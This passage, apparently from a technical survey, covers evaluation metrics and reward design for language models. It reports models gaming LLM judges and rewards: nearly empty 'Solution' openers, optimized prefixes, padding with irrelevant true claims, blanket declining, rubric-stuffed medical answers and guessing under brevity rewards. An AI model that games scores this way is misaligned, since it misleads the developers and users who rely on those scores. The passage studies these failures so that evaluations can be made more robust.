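On the four inflated measures, which run from 0 to 1, replacing a real summary with a contentless phrase raised the score by over 0.2 points. Adding such a phrase to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller ones. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose as a striking case, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date and 0.76 to the same claim followed by an assertion that it was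 supported.

QuestEval shows why the corrections are necessary. A measure that barely responds to anything would pass a test made up only of meaningless edits.

GPT-4o-mini, the measure that did best, has a different weakness because it relies partly on information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a summary that was true but unsupported by the document above one that was false but supported. The comparable error rate with unaltered documents was 0.2%. Such errors are still rare, but they matter when the source reports something new or disputed. Resistance to these two phrases also does not make language models safe judges in general. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the larger GPT-4o marked "Thought process:" as a correct answer to more than a quarter of the questions.

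The same kind of test can show how much padding inflates a combined score. Adding twenty true, well-sourced statements about Paris to the four-statement explanation of autumn leaves raises its citation recall from 3/4 to 23/24 but leaves its claim recall at 3/6. The geometric mean of the two therefore rises from 0.61 to 0.69.

### Selecting hard and asking people

Tests with planned cheats and edits don't show what happens when someone optimizes the score. A simple way to find out is to generate several answers to each question, keep the one with the highest score, and have people rate the answers kept. Gao and colleagues did this with ChatGPT on ALCE, keeping whichever of four answers had the highest automatic citation recall. The table gives scores before and after selection for the answers that people also rated.

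| Measure | Automatic score | Human score | Human gain as a share of automatic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, citation recall | 75.3 → 83.9 | 74.7 → 79.3 | 53% |
| ASQA, citation precision | 74.4 → 80.8 | 76.6 → 81.9 | 83% |
| ELI5, citation recall | 52.8 → 63.0 | 50.8 → 59.7 | 87% |
| ELI5, citation precision | 50.4 → 60.6 | 52.4 → 60.6 | 80% |

Selecting the highest-scoring answers on ASQA raised automatic recall by 8.6 points and human-rated recall by 4.6. The improvement is partly real, since people found better support in the selected answers, but the other 4.0 points are metric gaming by selection. The entailment model sometimes marks statements as supported when they aren't, and choosing the highest score favors answers with those errors. The measure did not overrate all answers, since the automatic and human scores were only 0.6 points apart before selection, and the automatic score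 was slightly lower than the human one for Vicuna-13B, where no selection was used.

The size of the human share has a simple interpretation in Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a score as quality plus random error, with both normally distributed. The share of the gain that is real is then, on average,

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}.$$

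A share of 53% would mean that differences in the automatic score among four answers to the same ASQA question came almost as much from error as from quality. This estimate is rough because citation recall has a maximum and human raters also make mistakes.

Under the same assumptions, the best of 100 answers lies about 2.4 times as far above the average as the best of four. The real gain and the gap would both grow by that factor, so a gap of 4.0 points would grow to about 10. A wider gap therefore shows that more of the score is false, but not that the selected answers use a new trick. A shrinking human share or falling human ratings as selection gets stricter would be more alarming. Testing at several levels, such as the best of 4, 16 and 64, would distinguish these cases.

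Evaluators should also check the qualities they did not select for. Across the whole benchmark, choosing ChatGPT's answers by citation recall improved their citations and hardly changed their correctness, which fell from 40.4 to 40.2 on ASQA and from 12.0 to 11.4 on ELI5.

When comparing a measure with human judgments, it helps to include a deliberately crude measure. Fan and colleagues included one based only on answer length. It matched the human verdict in 47.7% of comparisons, compared with 45.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the Chinese exam questions it reached 52.6%, almost level with GPT-4o's 53.2%. Without that baseline, 53% agreement might look like a modest success, because each comparison had three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie).

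### Replacing one part of the evaluation

If a ranking depends on one particular judge, it may say more about the judge than about the systems. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives a useful rule for tests in which a program plays the part of a human customer. The tester keeps everything else fixed, including the system, the scenario and the main measures, and runs the test with at least two simulated customers that behave differently. Let $\Delta m_1$ be a system's lead over the baseline with one simulated customer and $\Delta m_2$ its lead with the other. If

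$$\text{sign}(\Delta m_1) \ne \text{sign}(\Delta m_2),$$

or if the ranking of several systems changes, the tester has to report it and may not average it away. The rule works equally well for a judge, a source of evidence or a claim extractor, the program that splits an answer into claims.

The choice of claim extractor can reverse a ranking even when no extractor makes a mistake. Suppose answer A has one sentence that states three true facts and another that states one false fact. Answer B has three short sentences, two true and one false. An extractor that separates every fact gives A a factual precision of 3/4 and B 2/3. One that treats each sentence as a claim gives A 1/2 and B 2/3, which puts B ahead. Changing how claims are checked can also reverse a ranking. Llama fell behind Tulu when Chiang and Lee switched to checking claims against a single person's page.

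If two systems swap ranks between two versions of an evaluation, that does not prove that either version is wrong, and it may be chance if the systems are nearly equal. A ranking that stays the same in both versions can still be wrong. For example, Mistral's biographies scored higher for stating the obvious whether Jiang and colleagues checked them against Wikipedia or the web, because both sources confirm trivial claims.

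Running the same judge twice is a much weaker test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that judges with very repeatable verdicts often have a severe position bias, meaning that they favor an answer because of where it appears. Usami and colleagues saw an extreme case when they gave 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements to Llama-3.1-8B. In 58 of the pairs, the model picked the same position before and after they swapped the order. Swapping the order probably takes the least effort of any test in this procedure.

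A replacement test is still necessary even with the judge that has the best published record. *Reliability without Validity* also reports that judges' rankings changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

### Counting the faults an evaluation catches

Stress tests can also compare whole evaluations by counting how many planted faults each one detects. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) did this for evaluations of simulated users, the language models that stand in for people when developers test agents. Of the ten faults it planted, some made the simulated user favor one agent over another, some changed how a whole population of simulated users behaved, and some changed one user's goal, language or role.

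Among existing evaluations, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. The new evaluation introduced in the same work detected all ten, but the same researchers had chosen the faults. The older evaluations' misses are better evidence, since any of the missed faults could have distorted a comparison between agents without anyone noticing.

The table below applies the idea to an invented evaluation of answers about autumn leaves. An LLM judge rates fluency from 0 to 1, correctness is the share of six expected claims that the answer contains, and citation recall works as in ALCE. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.5 on all three. The four-statement explanation passes if the judge finds it fluent.

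| Cheat | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | What to change if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | Fails, 0 | Fails, 0/6 | Fails, 0 | Give empty answers a zero before any model sees them |
| The same polite reply to every question | Passes | Fails, 0/6 | Fails, 0 | Retrain the judge with such replies labeled as wrong, or replace it |
| Copy of the top search result | Probably passes | Fails if the passage contains fewer than three expected claims | Passes, 1 | Measure how much of the wording comes from a single source, and set a limit |
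| One correct sentence with a source | Passes | Fails, 1/6 | Passes, 1 | Check that the list of expected claims is complete, and keep the minimum for correctness |
| Twenty sourced facts about Paris | Passes | Fails, 0/6 | Passes, 1 | Require each credited claim to help answer the question |

The copied passage is the most likely to pass, because an LLM judge will probably rate encyclopedia text as fluent and a good search may return a passage with three or more of the expected claims. The one-line answer and the facts about Paris fail only on correctness, so both would pass if that measure were faulty. After fixing any measure, the evaluator should run all five cheats again, because a change that stops one can help another, as reweighting ALCE's scores did.

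Passing such a test shows only that an evaluation resists the cheats someone thought to try. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the null models' handwritten reply that had worked on GPT-4 won only 2.9% of the time, and an evaluator who stopped there would have called the judge robust. An automatic search for a better prefix raised the win rate to 95.4%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the win rate rose from 0.4% to 95.1%.

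Zhao and colleagues also came across the nearly empty responses by accident rather than by thinking up cheats. They were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge when the model's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was instead writing openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking correct.

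## What happens when models are trained on the combined score

A developer can also use an evaluation's score as the reward in training. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and the training program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. An answer can score higher because it is better or because it exploits a flaw in the scoring, and GRPO reinforces both. As a result, a flaw that a few planned cheats would miss can affect every answer the model gives.

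### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write accurate long answers without a search engine. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{preferred}],$$

where $[\text{preferred}]$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. VeriScore counts the claims, in a version that Chen and colleagues sped up from two minutes per answer to under five seconds, since training needs a score for every answer the model writes.

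Each of the other two terms is meant to prevent one way of gaming the score. Precision alone favors an answer with one safe claim, so the second term rewards detail. But a model can supply detail about something else. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues' model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to make such an answer lose to a more relevant one.

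The table shows the results of training on different combinations of the terms, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
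| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, light detail weight ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, heavy detail weight ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model trained on precision and detail did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers, although it would look best on claim counts alone. It has the highest precision and many more supported claims than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that general, true statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both numbers. Such statements are easier to get right, which also explains why a reward for detail raised precision.

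Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator, which limits an answer with one supported claim to a score of 1/2 but allows an answer with fifty to score 50/51. However, the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 when Chen and colleagues, before reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question.

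Because the combined score is a sum, a gain in one term can make up for a loss in another, as the heavy detail weight shows. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a natural logarithm, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, while winning the comparison adds 0.1. A model that loses the comparison by being less relevant can therefore recover most of that loss by doubling its supported claims. With $\lambda = 0.01$, doubling adds only 0.007. Chen and colleagues' main model leaves out the detail term, so the reward behind their headline result has only two terms.

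The judge's preference would not be enough by itself either. In 68.0% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred answers from QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, to answers from the comparable Qwen 2.5 32B, even though QwQ's precision was lower (38.3 versus 51.4).

Chen and colleagues used different models to score answers in training and testing, which makes it less likely that the gains come from one judge's quirks. Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance during training and GPT-4o during testing, and the claim checkers differed too. But both claim checkers follow VeriScore's steps, so both give credit for trivial or repeated claims. The study also had no human ratings.

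### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others, but none of the published results held up in full. They then used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the resulting models on biographies, general factual requests and two sets of short questions. None was substantially better than the original model.

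The table gives the results for biographies. The last two columns count a claim as supported only if it is also relevant to the request. F1@20 treats an answer with 20 supported claims as complete.

| Method | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
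| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. F1@20 correctly ranks it last. The reward probably did not cause the short answers, because they had already shrunk to three words in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate short answers. On the general requests, FAITH's precision was only 0.101 because Amatya and colleagues gave answers without claims a zero. Leaving those answers out would have raised it to 0.781.

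Amatya and colleagues also found that Chen and colleagues' reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. The relevance term was too weak to prevent this, contributing only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. However, the model trained on this reward did not pad its biographies more than the others did. About 36% of its biographies contained irrelevant claims, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that write full answers. These figures are probably too high, because people agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to remove a claim.

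The reproduction is weak evidence against the original result because it used a much smaller training budget. Amatya and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9, whereas the published rise was from 25.9 to 47.1, and the reward barely increased. Longer training might have produced the published gains, more padding, or both. This method's F1@20 on relevant claims rose by 0.017, the only statistically significant gain that did not come from near-empty answers.

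KnowRL gives a clearer example of a reward that favors declining to answer. Its correctness term gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $3p - 1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below 2/3. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions. In a fifth run, which followed the paper's settings and began with its supervised stage, the model declined only 0.2%.

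Amatya and colleagues tested the model that KnowRL's developers released on 500 SimpleQA questions. It answered two correctly, compared with nine for the model it was trained from, and the share of declined questions rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Measured accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because it leaves out declined questions.

### When adding up a rubric makes answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the way a reward combines its criteria can cause the failure, even when the criteria are sensible. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions using rubrics with up to 60 criteria each and the usual weighted sum as the reward.

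The trained model was tested on two scores from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Rubric coverage measures how well an answer meets a detailed checklist for its question, similar to the checklists used in training. Appropriateness uses held-out criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

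The answers also became about four times as long. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in long text. In another case, advice to call 911 did not appear until after 2,165 characters. Training on a summed score encourages this because a reminder to drink water can add as many points as the right decision about urgent care, and is much easier to get right.

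The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria. Each group's description also includes a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points regardless of the rest of the answer.

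Grouping criteria changes how much a model gains by meeting one of them. Suppose three criteria are each worth one point in a sum. If they are grouped so that the model earns the three points only by meeting all three, the expected gain from meeting one is three points multiplied by the probability that the other two are also met. That gain is 2.43 points if each of the other two has an independent probability of 0.9, but only 0.03 if each has a probability of 0.1. The model therefore gains most from meeting a criterion when it is already likely to meet the others in the group.

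The table compares ProRubric with other ways of changing the reward.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
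| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Answer length does not explain the loss of appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either. The drift penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model from learning much, as the model's coverage shows.

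Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so how the criteria are combined matters by itself. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well, which means strict all-or-nothing groups are not essential. Under both methods, no single criterion earns points alone.

A missing criterion seems to matter about as much as the combination rule. When the researchers kept the sum but added a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. But this criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so appropriateness is no longer an independent test of the result.

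None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. A model trained to imitate example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3, with a HealthBench coverage score of 35.1. One possible reason for its higher appropriateness is that choosing the best of six optimizes much less strongly for the rubric than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The examples may also have been better than anything the small model would have written. Imitation made the model worse on other measures, including a medical exam, where it lost 5.7 points.

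The measured loss depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another. It measured a loss of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the one used in training measured a loss of 8.2. Two judges that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the sum in 66% and 94% of the comparisons they decided.

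The effect also varies by subject. With a separate set of four general criteria, training on the summed score lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

### Testing a reward before training

An evaluator can look for bad incentives without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

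| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowers the score by less than a harmless paraphrase raises it. If the effects simply add up, dropping the advice and naming one more item raises an answer's score by about 6.4 points, and the trained model learned to write answers of this kind.

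ProRubric's failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. But its reward for naming an item equals its penalty for deleting the key advice, so a model can still use the original trick. The group scores are still added together, and the researchers accept that a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another.

The test also suggests that it helps to check a held-out score early in training. The researchers repeated the medical training and saved the model every 50 steps. The appropriateness score of the model trained on the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and ended at 23.8, so a check at step 50 would have revealed most of the decline.

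### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues found that language models learned to guess at mathematics problems when a second reward favored short answers. They explain this result with a small mathematical model that includes an easy behavior, such as guessing, and an intended one, such as solving the problem. Either behavior produces an answer that is both correct and short with probability $\eta$. In the remaining cases, the easy behavior earns only the brevity reward. The intended behavior earns only the correctness reward with probability $\rho$, and otherwise earns nothing.

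With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the intended behavior is correct 91% of the time, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$. The table gives the average reward for each behavior.

| | Easy behavior | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Brevity reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| **Sum** | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| **Minimum** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Gate on correctness** | 0.10 | 0.505 |

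Guessing gets a higher combined score, although guesses are wrong nine times in ten. Its advantage is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, or 0.09, which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. Guessing wins because it always earns the brevity score, even though brevity is worth no more than correctness here.

Li and colleagues prove that, in an averaged version of GRPO, the model ends up with the easy behavior whatever it did at first. In one calculation, the model initially produces the intended behavior 45% of the time, the easy behavior 5%, and something useless the other 50%. The intended behavior becomes more common at first, so early results can look reassuring, but the easy behavior then replaces it.

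Trust-anchored gating gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. With the setting used in the experiments, an answer scores 1 if it is correct and short, 0.5 if it is correct but not short, and 0 if it is wrong. The intended behavior then scores $0.1 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.505$ on average, about five times as much as guessing.

The minimum also prevents a high value of one reward from making up for a low value of the other, but in this example it does not favor solving the problem. It gives credit only for answers that are both correct and short, which are equally likely under both behaviors. A gate works better here because it treats the two rewards differently and still gives credit for a long correct answer.

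In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, the model trained with the gated brevity reward solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts (pass@4). Training on correctness alone gave 63.4%, the sum of the two rewards 22.0%, and their minimum 21.9%. The average answer was 175 tokens with the gate, compared with 310 with correctness alone. With the gate, 33.2% of answers were both correct and short, compared with 20.7% with the sum.

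Giving brevity a smaller weight seems simpler, and in the example above, the intended behavior earns more on average whenever brevity is worth less than 0.9 points. But GRPO can cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and two are short, each short answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{6/2}$, or 1.73, whether brevity is worth one point or a hundredth of a point.

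This makes a safe weight hard to find. In another test, Li and colleagues added a reward for giving a negative final answer, though the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. With the gate, the 4B model reached 0.632 and the 1.7B model 0.494.

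The pattern also appeared in programming, where the second reward was for fast programs. Training on the sum lowered Qwen3-1.7B's pass@4 from 0.176 to 0.096, as the model learned to write programs that ran quickly but gave wrong results. Training with the gate raised pass@4 to 0.355. All these tests are in mathematics and code, where a reference answer or test cases can settle whether an answer is correct more reliably than any check available for a long answer to an open question.

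### What gates cost

A strict gate can leave a model with little to learn from. If every answer in a group gets zero, all the advantages are zero too, so the model learns nothing from that group. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing the gate and there are eight answers per question, every answer fails in $0.95^8$, or 66%, of groups. The medical experiment had a similar problem when the researchers merged each rubric into one all-or-nothing requirement. About two thirds of the groups then had identical rewards, and coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for ProRubric.

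Gates also magnify the judge's errors, because one wrong verdict can erase the credit for everything that depends on it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (*Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, 2026) measured this with rubrics in which some criteria depend on others. For example, an answer should get less credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with three rewards. Its average score across medical, writing and legal benchmarks was 66.4 with a plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with a softer gate. The three rewards ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B.

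The soft gate reduces a criterion's score when the condition it depends on is doubtful, but doesn't always remove it. Let $p$ be the judge's score for a criterion, $q$ the score for its condition, and $r$ the share of credit that survives if the condition fails. The adjusted score is

$$p\,[q + (1-q)\,r].$$

Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.4 for getting the facts right. For a strong dependency, Lv and colleagues set $r$ to 0.2, so the evidence score becomes $0.9 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.47$. A sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 would count none of it.

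On human-labeled cases, the soft gate kept 64.8% of the credit that deserved to count, while hard gates kept 23.1%. In a blind comparison, people preferred answers from the model trained with the soft gate to those from the model trained with the sum 72.9% of the time, excluding ties. However, the main scores come from rubrics, so they are more like the medical experiment's measure of coverage than its measure of appropriateness.

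A gate also depends on the quality of the measure it uses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics separate essential criteria from additional ones, and an answer earns nothing if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Compared with training on final answers alone, the method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the grader checks each criterion, so the gate may account for only part of the gain.

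Yu and colleagues also tested whether their grader could be fooled. It wrongly credited 11.5% of responses that never stated a final answer and 18.0% of responses written to fool it. These rates rose to 15.7% and 22.4% when the grader could see the reference values, probably because it sometimes copied a value from the reference instead of finding it in the response. When such an error opens the gate, training can reinforce it.

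The developer also has to choose which measure to use as the gate. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model's output least. A trick is usually something the original model almost never did, so a reward that encourages one tends to change the output a lot. This method selected correctness in every setting they tested. But a small change does not prove that a reward measures the right thing. A reward for fluency might barely change a model that already writes well, so the method could select fluency as the gate.

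### Rewarding correctness and citations together

Correctness and citation quality conflict less than correctness and brevity, because one well-sourced sentence that states an expected fact can earn both rewards. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues' model cited its sources much better when trained on both rewards than on correctness alone, which did not encourage good citations. A reward that only counted citations would be much riskier, because post-trained models often invent sources when asked for them.

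But the training rewarded the measure that improved, and copying a source also raises it. Huang and colleagues neither rewarded fluency nor used it in their main analysis, so their main results cannot rule out that some of the gain came from copying.

A gate on correctness might not prevent this. Applying Li and colleagues' formula to the average ASQA scores, with correctness as the gate and citation recall as the second reward, gives ChatGPT $0.404 \times (1 + 0.736)/2 = 0.351$. The two-sentence copy gets 0.188, but the copy of the whole top passage gets 0.350. This comparison is rough because in training the gate would apply to each answer separately. If a slightly better search raised the whole passage's correctness from 35.1 to 35.2, copying would score higher than ChatGPT's answers.
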